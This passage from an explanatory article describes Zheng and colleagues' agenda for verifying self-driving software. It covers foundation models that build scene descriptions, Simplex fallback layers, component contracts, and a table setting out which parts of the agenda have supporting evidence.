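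Zheng and colleagues would rather change the driving software. They propose using foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks such as those behind chatbots, to help build an explicit description of the scene, with objects, positions and relations. Conventional software would then reason about that description, so the foundation models wouldn't control the vehicle directly. This design produces the intermediate results that contracts need, but those results can still be wrong. If the description omits a pedestrian, the car can hit that person even when the reasoning is flawless.

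### Which parts of the agenda have been tried

The agenda combines this architecture with testing, formal verification and a Simplex layer that takes over while the vehicle is operating. Zheng and colleagues report no experiment on the combination. The evidence they cite concerns separate parts, in various machines:

| Proposal | Evidence that Zheng and colleagues cite |
|---|---|
| Simplex switching based on predicted motion | Working methods since 2014, and a recent version for a learned navigation system |
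| Blocking a learned controller's unsafe actions | Demonstrated for controllers that learn by trial and error |
| Tests generated from traffic rules and crash reports | Two systems for driving software |
| An explicit scene description between perception and decisions | A system that helps drones choose landing sites |
| Outputs that carry their own uncertainty and conditions of validity | Partial: statistical limits on perception errors |
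| Rules for combining proofs, test results and road data into one claim | None; an open research problem |
| Re-checking only the affected contracts after an update | None for a whole vehicle |

The untested rows matter most for an end-to-end proof because they concern how the links connect. As the chain of contracts showed, combining evidence is difficult because a proof about braking and a 99.9% test result for detection cannot be averaged into one level of confidence. Zheng and colleagues therefore reject a single confidence score and want each claim to keep its own assumptions.

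Their agenda also uses testing to set some of the Simplex layer's thresholds, such as how much uncertainty should trigger the safe controller. They call these thresholds empirical. A layer that switches controllers based on measured uncertainty may be good, but its guarantee is statistical, unlike that of a layer that switches based on a proven stopping distance.

The proposed order of work is sensible. Researchers would begin with tasks where a program can check the answer, move on to contracts between components, and only then attempt to verify a whole vehicle in operation. Under this proposal, directly verifying unrestricted foundation models remains a distant challenge, and safe deployment need not wait for it. The neural-network competitions show how to measure progress, but their tasks cover only the network or a controller with a simple model of the machine. A comparable benchmark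 for driving would have to include a sensor, a detector, a deadline and brakes, and score the tools on whether the car stops.
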